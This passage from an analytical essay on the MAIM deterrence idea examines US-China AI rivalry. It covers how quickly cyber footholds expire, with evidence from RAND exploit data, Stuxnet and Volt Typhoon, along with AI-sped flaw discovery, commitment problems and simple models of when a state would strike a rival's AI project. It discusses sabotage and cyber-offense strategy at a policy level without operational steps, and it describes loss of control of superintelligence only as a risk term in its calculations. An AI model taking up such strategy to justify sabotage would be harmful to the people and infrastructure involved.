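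The United States also has less need for sabotage than China does, because it already slows Chinese AI by restricting chip exports, which carries far less risk than breaking into a data center. China has some leverage too, since JPMorganChase says it controls "critical nodes in the hardware supply chain," but that has not stopped American companies from building most of the world's AI compute. If MAIM operates today, it is probably mainly a Chinese threat against American projects.

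### What would change the answer

American export policy could change the balance fastest. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so selling China a million of them would add more compute than Huawei is likely to produce in 2026. The Institute for Progress, which argues that chips made for China come at the expense of American customers, says Nvidia made 250,000 H200s for China and then reportedly moved some of that production to newer chips. Larger sales would give China less reason to strike, because it would have more to lose and a better chance of catching up, but they would also give it more compute to make a bid of its own.

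China's own factories are unlikely to close the gap this decade. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to use only Chinese-made memory. Even with ten times as much smuggled memory as China's domestic supply for Huawei that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping the export controls, reaches a similar conclusion. It puts Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, under what it considers very aggressive assumptions.

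Losing TSMC would narrow the gap between the two countries more than anything Huawei has planned. The United States would still have its existing chips, but they would be much harder to replace, so attacks on American sites would do more lasting damage. The potential loss also grows with demand. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a country that kept its supply could rebuild faster every year, while a country without one would fall further behind.

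American companies are also making their largest sites larger. The five biggest that Epoch AI expects by 2028 are all in the United States. Each would draw 1.5 to 2.3 gigawatts for computing, compared with about a third of a gigawatt at Horinger. China would then need fewer successful attacks to do the same proportion of damage.

Delaney mentions that Chinese researchers may turn to more efficient designs because they have fewer chips. If a discovery sharply reduced the compute needed for advanced AI, so that 15 units were enough to build superintelligence, export controls would no longer hold China back. The United States would then need a way to stop a rival's project as much as China does now.

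## Cyber access that expires if it is not used

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project by hacking has to get into the rival's computers beforehand and stay there unnoticed. It loses that access when the rival finds the intrusion or fixes the flaw that made it possible. A missile, by contrast, will probably still work after a year in its silo, even if the enemy knows it is there.

The early steps of MAIM's escalation ladder depend on this kind of access. Hendrycks and colleagues call preparing cyberattacks on AI data centers a "tame" problem, meaning it has clear boundaries and a clear test of success. They call signaling intent a "wicked" problem, which has neither. They are right about signaling, but preparation may be less tame than they think, because the attacker has to keep redoing it as access expires.

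### Why a foothold makes a poor threat

Software contains many mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider take control of a computer. Such a flaw is a zero-day if nobody has released a fix for it, and a program that takes advantage of a flaw is an exploit. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of undisclosed flaws, explains why the owner of an exploit can't be sure it still works. Programmers rewrite old code for ordinary reasons and may remove a flaw without knowing it was there. An exploit that works in a laboratory may also fail on a real system that is busier or has slightly different software. The attacker could try it on the real target, but a failed attempt might alert the defender.

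Nuclear powers can parade their missiles without making them less useful. If China told the United States exactly how it could shut down a data center in Texas, engineers would immediately try to fix the vulnerability. If China gave no details, the United States might think China was bluffing. A government with several ways into a rival's systems could reveal one to prove that it has others, but the rival would then search harder for the rest.

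Secrecy can also leave the two sides with different beliefs about who is deterred. Suppose an AI developer evicts a rival government from its systems without announcing it. The developer now feels safer starting a dangerous project, while the rival still believes it can stop one.

Spying and sabotage often rely on the same cyber access, so a routine security upgrade in California could end both at once. Officials in Beijing could see that as the start of a breakout.

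### How long undisclosed flaws last

Ablon and Bogart had unusually good data because a group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY, gave RAND information about more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The public still did not know about more than half of these exploits when the data ended.

Ablon and Bogart estimated from 127 of the exploits that one lasts an average of 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic, such as the type of flaw or the operating system, that predicted a long life, although the sample may have been too small. A planner therefore can't simply stockpile the exploits that will last longest.

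In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the stockpile, but over the full 14 years they found 40 percent. Once BUSBY's researchers had a suitable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. The slowest exploit took 955 days.

Ablon and Bogart thought the collection was fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might have, but all of it came from one supplier. They had to leave out some exploits because of ongoing operations. Some exploits they counted as alive may have been dead, since companies do not always announce their fixes. Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The 5.7 percent figure compares one private collection with public disclosures, whereas a contest between the United States and China would depend on the overlap between two secret collections.

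A foothold can also outlast the flaw that created it, or disappear sooner if the owner replaces the computer. AI developers change their training software constantly, so access to a training run probably expires faster than the RAND average. Access to the equipment that controls power and cooling may last longer. Ablon and Bogart note that operators of industrial control systems often keep old versions running because upgrading would disrupt their business. They call a flaw "immortal" if it is in a product that its maker no longer updates.

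A government that wants a lasting threat may therefore prefer access to a power plant over access to a model. But attacking a power plant is higher on the escalation ladder, so the access that lasts longest may also be the most dangerous to use.

### The pressure to act before access disappears

An example with invented numbers shows how cyber access that may expire can push a government to act early. Suppose a government can use such access to stop a rival's AI project. Stopping it would harm the government by 30 units, counting reprisals, while a successful bid for dominance by the rival would harm it by 100. Any bid would come in two years. Let p be the chance of a bid and q the chance that the access still works when the bid comes.

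Acting now costs 30. Waiting costs nothing if there is no bid, 30 if there is a bid and the foothold still works, and 100 if there is a bid and the foothold has gone. Acting now looks better when:

**p > 30 / (100 − 70q)**

If access is certain to last, q is 1 and the threshold is 100 percent, so the government has no reason to hurry. The table uses RAND's average exploit life of 6.9 years and assumes that exploits expire at a constant rate, independently of one another.

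| What the attack depends on | Chance that access lasts two years | Chance of a bid that justifies acting now |
|---|---|---|
| One exploit | 75% | 63% |
| Four exploits, all of them necessary | 31% | 38% |
| One exploit, with two spares | 98% | 96% |

An elaborate attack is therefore much more perishable than a simple one, and a few spares remove most of the pressure to use it.

The example exaggerates the case for acting early because it assumes that sabotage now would prevent a bid two years later. A developer that can recover within months will be back at work long before then and will probably have closed the foothold. Sabotage is most useful just before a project succeeds, so the attacker with access has a reason to wait, but also a reason to fear that its access won't last that long.

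Strategists have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Martin Libicki argued in 2007 that a cyberattack, like any surprise, is best saved for when it is most needed, which would make governments less quick to attack. Andrew Krepinevich argued in 2012 that governments face a choice to "use it or lose it," which would make them quicker to attack. In 2014 Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev built a model in which either can be right. It favors early use when access will soon expire anyway, and waiting until the stakes are high when using the access would end it.

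*Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, disputes the common claim that a cyberweapon works only once. The attacker can use it again until the victim notices the attack, finds the flaw, studies the weapon, and then creates and installs a fix.

The start of a war is an obvious time to use access that might not last. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. Viasat later shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The attack suggests that a government that has decided to fight will want to use such access at the beginning, although the attack did not cause the war.

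### What Stuxnet delayed

Most experts attribute Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, to the United States and Israel. Ablon and Bogart note that it relied on four zero-day flaws in Microsoft software. Engineers at the Natanz enrichment plant looked for ordinary faults, and Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there.

The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the American government thought the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Outside analysts were more skeptical because Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The lower estimates seem more plausible if delay means the time Iran needed to restore its output, but the officials may also have counted expansion Iran would otherwise have completed.

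After security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010, they published detailed studies of it and Microsoft fixed the flaws it exploited. The attackers lost a method that had taken years to develop, and other governments and criminals could study the code. Iran put more effort into its own cyber forces. According to the journalist David Sanger, however, President Obama let the attacks continue for a time after the worm had escaped.

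Rebecca Slayton concluded in a 2017 article that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, because precise physical damage requires extensive skilled preparation. In her view, hackers succeed so often mainly because defenders manage their systems badly and because stealing data is simpler than controlling a machine. But she also estimated that both sides thought the benefits were about a hundred times greater than the costs, so expense probably had little influence on their decisions. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would be even less likely to worry about cost.

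Planning for Stuxnet began around 2006, and Natanz used the same basic centrifuge for years. An AI project would be harder to sabotage in one respect, because a saboteur who needed four years to prepare an attack on a data center might find that its owner had replaced the chips and most of the software. But even a six-month delay could decide a close AI race, whereas the same delay mattered much less to a nuclear program that had been running for decades.

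Stuxnet may also give an inflated idea of what hackers can do. Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview with a researcher at ETH Zurich, describes past operations as often messier and less successful than news coverage suggested. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that few have had broad and lasting effects because attackers could not confidently predict what their operations would do, struggled with their own governments' secrecy rules, and had too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

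### Footholds that last for years

In May 2023, Microsoft exposed a group of Chinese state hackers that it called Volt Typhoon. The following February, American agencies reported that the group had kept access to some organizations' systems for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transportation and water companies. The agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because much of the access had little value for spying. China denies involvement.

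Volt Typhoon often used stolen passwords and ordinary software already on its victims' computers. A company cannot remove such an intruder just by fixing a software flaw, so RAND's figures may understate how long a patient state can keep its access. In January 2024 the US Justice Department said it had disrupted a network of hundreds of hijacked American routers that the group was using to hide its activity. Security researchers later reported that the group was rebuilding the network.

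China knew from May 2023, when Volt Typhoon was exposed, that American companies were searching for its hackers, yet no known disruptive attack followed. This suggests that the risk of losing access does not by itself force governments to use it. The hackers may have kept enough access that China did not need to hurry. China may also have thought the stakes too low to justify an attack, since there was no war over Taiwan and it could expect to find new ways in before one began.

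The exposure may also have delivered a warning that China couldn't easily have sent itself. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. American officials took this as an admission. A foothold can still work as a signal after the victim finds it, as long as the victim believes there are more.

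In *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, Smeets (2018) criticizes leaders for calling for offensive cyber forces without a clear idea of their strategic advantages. He has also argued that the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers, presumably because they can keep replacing them. This short life may also help explain why governments hack to spy far more often than to destroy. The United States and China could probably maintain many ways into each other's AI projects, while a smaller state with a single good exploit would feel more pressure to use it before it stops working.

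Cyberattacks have rarely led to war. In June 2019 President Trump called off an air strike on Iran after it shot down an American drone, and the United States attacked Iranian computer systems instead. Iran did not respond with military force. In a survey experiment published that year, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with similar effects. This suggests that sabotage is less likely to escalate than a missile strike, but if governments expect little retaliation, they also have less reason to leave their access unused.

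### When more searching helps the defender

Spending more on cybersecurity does not always favor the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled a contest in which an attacker and a defender search the same software for flaws. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender misses. If the software has N flaws, the attacker looks hard enough to find A of them and the defender hard enough to find D, the expected number of usable flaws is:

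**A × (N − D) / N**

Neither side can find more flaws than exist. Suppose there are 10. If each side finds 2, the attacker has, on average, 1.6 that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds 5, then falls to 1.6 if each finds 8 and to zero if each finds all 10. At first the two sides tend to find different flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Eventually the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving the attacker few to use.

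In their model, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. If both sides use similar tools and find similar flaws, the defender does better than the formula implies. They think the short-run effect of automated searching is uncertain, but that in the long run it should favor the defender if the defender's tools can find a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

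Defenders may not take the opportunity. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result depends on companies investing in defense. They also have to install the fixes. Suppose each side finds 8 of the 10 flaws, but the defender has fixed only 4 of those it found. The attacker would then have 4.8 usable flaws on average, nearly twice as many as when each side found 5 and the defender fixed all 5 it found.

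A government that keeps flaws secret to threaten foreign data centers makes this problem worse at home. American and Chinese developers use much of the same open-source software, so a flaw the National Security Agency keeps for use against a Chinese AI company may also expose American ones. Because others seldom rediscover the same flaw, keeping it secret is a reasonable gamble for a year or two, but a worse one if the threat has to last until governments can verify each other's restraint.

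### Faster discovery and slower repair in 2026

AI has greatly sped up the search for software flaws. In an April 2026 opinion article in The Wire China, Yang and Zhang describe the alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is extraordinarily good at finding and exploiting flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic at first gave access only to a small group of American organizations that build or maintain critical software. Yang and Zhang point out that these organizations still have to fix the flaws the model finds. Security teams have limited time, managers have to approve changes, and updating a large company's older software can take months or years.

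The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. AI can compress much of an attacker's preparation into fewer steps, but installing a fix requires several teams to coordinate and check that nothing breaks. According to the report, AI will probably favor attackers in the near term but could favor defenders later if they keep investing. In an expert survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57 percent of respondents said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, although more than 80 percent thought it very likely to improve every defensive task they were asked about.

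AI can write fixes too. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and fixed 43 of them. A company still has to test a fix before installing it on a system that has to keep running.

Publishing a fix can briefly increase the risk of attack, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a LessWrong post that expects AI discovery to favor defense in the long run, warns that anyone who hasn't installed the fix becomes vulnerable immediately. A government might lose its access to an AI company that installs the fix promptly, but still be able to use the same flaw against the company's slower electricity supplier. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* similarly expects attackers to concentrate on old software that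 defenders cannot reliably fix.

The cost of running the best models may also help attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS report, notes that defenders may not be able to afford to check all their systems with the most capable AI, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. AI developers can afford such checks more easily than most companies, and they have early access to their own models. Their power and cooling suppliers usually have neither advantage.

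These changes probably shorten the life of individual exploits. Many of the flaws governments have kept for years are deep in old code, which AI can now search far more thoroughly than people could. If the average life of an exploit fell from 6.9 years to one year, the chance that it would last two years would fall from 75 percent to 14 percent. The government in the earlier example would then act now if it thought the chance of a bid was above 33 percent, instead of 63 percent.

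Access in general may not become more perishable, because AI also helps attackers replace what they lose. Sulmeyer expects AI to expand the strategic potential of cyberattacks mainly by easing the shortage of experts. A government that could find a new way in within a month would have little reason to use its existing access early. The danger is greatest when a government is losing exploits faster than it can replace them, which is more likely for the country with weaker AI. That country would also be the most afraid of losing the AI race.

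### Measuring how long access lasts

Ablon and Bogart suggested analyzing similar data again after about ten years, and their data ended in March 2016. A new study could show whether exploits from the past two or three years are expiring faster than older ones did. It should also record how long owners took to replace expired exploits, because a shorter average life matters little if a replacement takes only days.

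Data on how long AI developers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers each take to install a fix after its release would be just as useful. Researchers could also give several AI systems the same software and measure how often they find the same flaws. If the overlap is high, defenders who run those systems first can expect to remove much of what an attacker would find. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog about the gap between finding and fixing flaws calls for public figures on how many vulnerabilities new models find per watt on a standard set of chips. Such figures would help distinguish improvements in the models from heavier spending on computing.

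Some broader measures already exist. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* describes a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain for tracking trends in threats, vulnerabilities and the harm from attacks. According to Aspen Digital, the results suggest that defenders may be gaining, especially in software security. But these measures cover the whole internet, and a foreign intelligence agency trying to break into one AI company will put in far more effort than the average criminal.

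Intelligence agencies have the most relevant data, on how many footholds they lose each year and how quickly they regain access, but they are unlikely to publish it. Outsiders can instead watch what happens after governments expose groups such as Volt Typhoon. If the same hackers are back in the same networks within weeks, access is renewable and its holders lose little by waiting. If they stay out for a year or more, a government that still has a working foothold in a rival's AI project has more reason to worry about losing it.

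## Whether the prize, not the ease of attack, drives the danger

A government with the access to sabotage a rival's data center still needs a reason to do it. Electricity grids and undersea cables are also easy to damage, but great powers at peace seldom wreck each other's, because they would gain little and risk a lot. The danger may therefore come mainly from what governments stand to gain or lose in the AI race. War becomes likely if losing looks fatal and no winner can credibly promise restraint.

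The two explanations call for different policies. If fragile data centers are the main problem, reinforcing them and keeping spare chips will help. If the prize is the main problem, a well-protected project could frighten its rivals even more, and governments would do better to make coming second in the race less dangerous.

### Why a winner's promise is hard to believe

A large first-strike advantage is one reason two governments may fail to find a settlement that would avoid a war. Another, in James Fearon's 1995 account, is the commitment problem. A settlement may suit both sides today, but one of them will have a reason to break it later, and no court can force a government to keep it.

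An example with invented numbers shows how this can cause a war. Two states, one declining and one rising, share 10 units of value a year for ten years, or 100 in total. If they fight this year, the declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning everything, and each side loses 20 units whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 50 units to the declining state and 10 to the rising one. Both would prefer a settlement that gave the declining state 6 units a year and the rising state 4.

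But by next year, the declining state's chance of winning will have dropped to 20 percent. Fighting for the remaining 90 units would then be worth 18 minus 20, or -2 units, so the rising state could keep everything without fear of war. Peace guarantees the declining state at most this year's 10 units, so it attacks now. The rising state's leaders may sincerely mean to hand over 6 units a year, but they can't bind their successors, or even themselves once they no longer have to.

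In his 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately. The speed matters because a rising state can offer only what it has now to keep the peace. If the declining state's chance of winning would fall only to 68 percent by next year, fighting then would still be worth about 41 units to it. The rising state would have to keep offering at least that much, and it could make waiting as good as fighting now by giving up about 9 of this year's 10 units.

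Powell also considered prizes that seem impossible to divide, as sole possession of superintelligence might be. Two governments could avoid a war over such a prize by tossing a coin, but only if the loser would accept the result. A loser that could still fight would have no reason to accept it, so this too is a commitment problem. For the same reason, Washington and Beijing could not settle the AI race by lottery.

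An intelligence recursion would shift power unusually fast. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth. They quote a forecast that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. AI is also hard to bargain over in stages, because compute is a source of future power. A country that gave up half its chips to reassure a rival would have less to bargain with the following year.

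Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments. That could eventually solve the problem, but the trailing government needs the commitment before its rival has AGI, because afterward the rival has much less reason to offer one.

### A condition for preventive attack

The prize and the ease of attack can be put into one calculation. A government fears that a rival will win the AI race and has to decide whether to attack the rival's project. Four quantities matter:

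- e, the chance that a strike stops a rival that would otherwise have won
- q, the chance that the rival wins if nobody strikes
- L, the government's loss if the rival wins
- C, the cost of striking, including reprisals

If the government waits, its expected loss is qL. If it strikes, it pays C, and the rival may still win if the strike fails, so its expected loss is C + (1 − e)qL. Striking is better when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

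**e × q × L > C**

The table uses illustrative numbers, with C at 20 and q at 0.3.

| Loss if the rival wins (L) | Expected loss from waiting (qL) | Chance of success that would justify a strike (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | None is high enough |
| 100 | 30 | Above 67% |
| 1,000 | 300 | Above 7% |

Because the chance of success (e) and the prize (L) are multiplied, neither explains the danger alone, and doubling either makes a strike more attractive by the same amount. A strike with an 80 percent chance of success isn't worth its cost if L is 50, because it avoids an expected loss of only 12. A strike with a 5 percent chance isn't worth its cost even if L is 1,000, because it avoids an expected loss of only 15.

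Estimates of L can vary far more than estimates of the chance of success, though. The chance that an attack on a large project succeeds can't exceed 100 percent, and reasonable estimates might run from 10 to 90 percent, a ninefold range. Estimates of L could run from the loss of some export markets to the end of the country's independence. Two advisers who disagree about whether to attack are therefore more likely to disagree about the size of the prize than about how easy the target is to attack. Better defenses could cut the chance of success from 80 percent to 8, but a tenfold rise in L would cancel the benefit.

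The available evidence suggests that an attack on one or two sites would delay a project by weeks or months. That delay could decide a race in which the two sides are only a month apart, but it may have almost no effect on who wins if the rival is two years ahead. A strike can therefore hit every target and still have a low e, so e is not simply the chance that the missiles hit.

The risks of striking can also outweigh a large prize. Suppose an attack carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, which the government scores as a loss of 5,000. That alone adds 500 to C, so a strike would make no sense at L = 1,000, even if it were certain to succeed. Nuclear weapons may therefore deter an attack on an AI project even if the project's owner would be unlikely to use them.

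A war over something other than AI could lower the cost instead, because a government already fighting risks less by adding data centers to its targets. With C at 2, even the smallest prize in the table would justify a strike with a 14 percent chance of success. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector during a war over Taiwan, to pressure it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Ease of attack would matter much more in such a war than in a peacetime AI race.

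The condition leaves out the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, which can make a government strike even if it doesn't want to stop anyone's project. It also assumes the government must strike now or never. A government that could strike just as effectively next year would usually do better to wait and see whether its rival gets close.

### What reassurance would have to achieve

The commitment problem affects the calculation by changing L. When the stakes are very high, a merely plausible promise of restraint does little to discourage a strike. Suppose a government would lose 1,000 if a rival won and fully exploited its victory, but nothing if the rival kept a promise to share the benefits and leave others alone. If the government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rival will keep the promise, L is 500, and a strike needs only a 13 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. If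 it thinks the chance is 90 percent, L is 100, and the strike needs a 67 percent chance of success. At 95 percent, no strike is worthwhile.

Mueller thinks positive incentives work best when the benefits are ongoing, depend on good behavior and leave each side with little reason to back out. He suggests that a multinational AI project could reassure China even if it excluded China, as long as China expected America's allies to restrain the United States. A single large payment would not have the same effect, because the winner could make it and then do as it liked.

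Mueller also points to Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an example of strategic desperation. A government may attack despite a poor chance of success if the alternative looks bad enough. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might plausibly feel the same desperation. Threats of punishment would do little to deter them, since they would already expect disaster.

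### Whether the leader or the follower attacks

The leading country may be a greater danger than the trailing one, although MAIM's supporters mostly imagine the trailing country sabotaging the leader. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined which factors raise or lower the risk of preventive war and how they apply to AGI, using three scenarios and assuming that rapid technical progress continues. They concluded that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

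The preventive-attack condition offers one possible reason. A state that already has AGI might see an 80 percent chance that its rival will soon catch up, and might expect its new defenses to halve its losses from attacking, from 20 to 10. If it valued its monopoly at 100, a strike would need only a 13 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. A trailing state with the same 100 at stake needs 67 percent in the table, because it is less sure that the leader will win and more exposed to reprisal. These numbers are again invented, and Burdette and Demelash may weigh the factors differently.

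In the closest historical case, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. It had few bombs at first and poor intelligence about Soviet facilities, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. A monopoly on AGI would be more tempting if it removed such obstacles. The precedent supports Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely, but it is little help in judging which state would be more likely to start one.

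Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either superpower would attack to stop the other's AI project. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the program, and it is hard to imagine a government risking war with a nuclear power over activity that appears harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's best AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of self-reinforcing improvements. Clear evidence of this may not exist, since AI systems are much harder to count and compare than missiles.

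*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the RAND study, reaches the same conclusion about monopolies. The newsletter Import AI summarized it as finding that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This leaves government advisers with a dilemma. If AGI will transform the balance of power, leaders need to know, but telling them could make them more willing to attack.

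Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military and coercive potential of AGI when its rival is nervous. He admits that the American government has relatively little influence over these expectations. AI companies have more, and they have strong reasons to advertise enormous gains because they want investment. Claims meant to attract investors could lead Chinese officials to raise their estimate of L.

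### How far nuclear weapons limit the prize

Losing the race would be fatal only if the winner could overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons, and Fearon doubts it could. In his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he also argues that nuclear weapons make economic size much less important to a country's survival.

His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's, and a minuscule economy by comparison. Before nuclear weapons, a country like this would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now its nuclear forces make invasion very unlikely, and America hasn't been able to force it to disarm despite having a far larger arsenal. It is not clear why that would change if AGI made the American economy ten times bigger.

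Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the larger and more skilled side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country with weaker conventional forces can still outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the issue. The winner of the AI race would therefore find it hard to coerce China or the United States over anything they considered vital.

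Countries could also respond to new defenses. Fearon notes that Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses cannot stop, apparently in part because it worries about American defenses. If AGI produced a nearly perfect missile shield, rivals might smuggle small nuclear devices into the defended country. Such measures would keep nuclear retaliation possible but make the world more frightening, and Fearon acknowledges that they would be dangerous and costly.

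His argument matters a great deal for the preventive-attack condition, because whether a strike is worthwhile depends more on the government's confidence in its own nuclear deterrent than on anything about the rival's data centers. Suppose a rival's victory would cost the government 40 in lost trade and influence, plus another 1,000 if the rival could disarm and subjugate it. If the government trusts its deterrent and puts the chance of subjugation after a defeat at 2 percent, L is 60, and no strike is worthwhile at the costs used in the table. If it puts the chance at 50 percent, L is 540, and a strike needs only a 12 percent chance of success.

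Fearon accepts that AGI could be militarily useful. Better targeting could help a country seize territory that its opponent would not use nuclear weapons to defend, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as one danger. Countries without nuclear weapons also have much more to lose. L is therefore substantial for many governments, but it should be well below the value of national survival for a country with secure nuclear forces.

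Leaders might not believe Fearon, however. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a government could feel compelled to attack first if it expected to lose its nuclear deterrent soon. Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely and worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis. A government that doubted its deterrent could hide more missiles instead of bombing a data center, which would be much safer if there were time.

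### The jackpot objection to MAIM

Another criticism of MAIM is that a government may keep trying to build superintelligence, however often its rivals interfere, if the possible gain is large enough. Nuclear deterrence works because starting a war would be disastrous, whereas building superintelligence might bring almost unlimited wealth and power, and sabotage would only delay or damage the project.

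The arithmetic partly supports the view that the prize drives the danger. A project that costs 10 is worth starting for a prize of 100 unless sabotage is at least 90 percent likely to succeed, but for a prize of 10,000 the threshold rises to 99.9 percent. If the prize is infinite, only certain sabotage will deter a government that faces no other punishment. A larger prize also gives rivals more reason to attack, since they lose more by coming second. A very large prize could therefore produce both a race and a sabotage campaign, with neither side deterred.

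Infinite payoffs are a poor basis for policy, however. Fearon argues that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational course would be to immediately destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Political leaders also have elections and rivals at home to worry about, and they rarely stake everything on a small chance of an enormous gain.

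The prize may also carry a risk of catastrophe. Suppose a government values a controlled superintelligence at 1,000 but sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which it counts as a loss of 10,000. The expected value is 900 minus 1,000, or −100, so the government shouldn't build the system even if nobody threatens it. A mathematical model from RAND treats the decision to accelerate AGI similarly, as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and perceived risks such as loss of control or war. If both governments took the risk of losing control this seriously, they would have much less need to deter each other.

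One government that thought the risk negligible would still be enough to restart the race. It would expect a great prize, while the more cautious government would expect a disaster and so have an even stronger motive for sabotage.

### What players did when they thought they might lose

No government has yet faced this decision, so researchers have used simulations to see how people might approach it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. A facilitator played the US national security adviser, and the participants discussed what to recommend to the president.

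The participants first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion trying to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claimed to have reached AGI by crossing a performance threshold, and asked the government for direct support. The participants had to judge whether the timetable and the claim were credible, and how much time they had to respond.

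Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and looked for ways to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. How participants viewed that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make the relationship with China less stable.

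The participants who worried mainly about falling behind recommended countering China's progress or accelerating America's, while those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. This fits the view that the perceived prize drives aggressive policy, since people given the same facts about China's project wanted different responses depending on what they thought AGI would do.

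Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in the board game Intelligence Rising, teams playing governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI." The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

Simulations like these are useful for exposing confusion. Two Moonshots showed that officials would need a way to check a company's claim to have AGI before they could decide how to respond. Simulations can also reveal options that planners had overlooked. We can't use them to estimate the probability of war, because players don't risk their own cities and the designers decide how large the prize is and whether an attack works. Participants in Two Moonshots advised only the American side, so the exercise provides little evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to losing.

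A better-designed series could separate the prize from the ease of attack. RAND has the experience to run one, since its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of "Day After" AGI simulations. Organizers could tell half the groups that the winner's advantage would last for decades, and the other half that rivals would catch up within a year. Within each half, some groups could face a fragile data center and others a well-protected one. If the decision to attack depended much more on how long the advantage would last than on how fragile the data center was, the prize would be the better explanation, at least among the kind of people who take part.

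### Whether the gains will be gradual and shared

If AI produces many moderate advantages that spread quickly, L is small and the case for a preventive attack fails. Mazarr expects this, and others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons.

Fearon emphasizes the work that follows an invention. An AI system might design an excellent drone swarm, but people would have to build factories, change production lines and train armed forces to use it. People and organizations with conflicting interests would make thousands of decisions along the way. Mueller expects more than a few years to pass between the arrival of AGI and its wide use in major economies and armed forces.

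Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, do not expect the major powers to reach important milestones at substantially different times. A country with a temporary lead would be unsure how large it was or how long it would last, which would make a bold attempt to exploit it less attractive. They expect commercial developers to keep publicizing their breakthroughs, so rivals should have a fairly good idea where they stand. Espionage could shorten a lead further.

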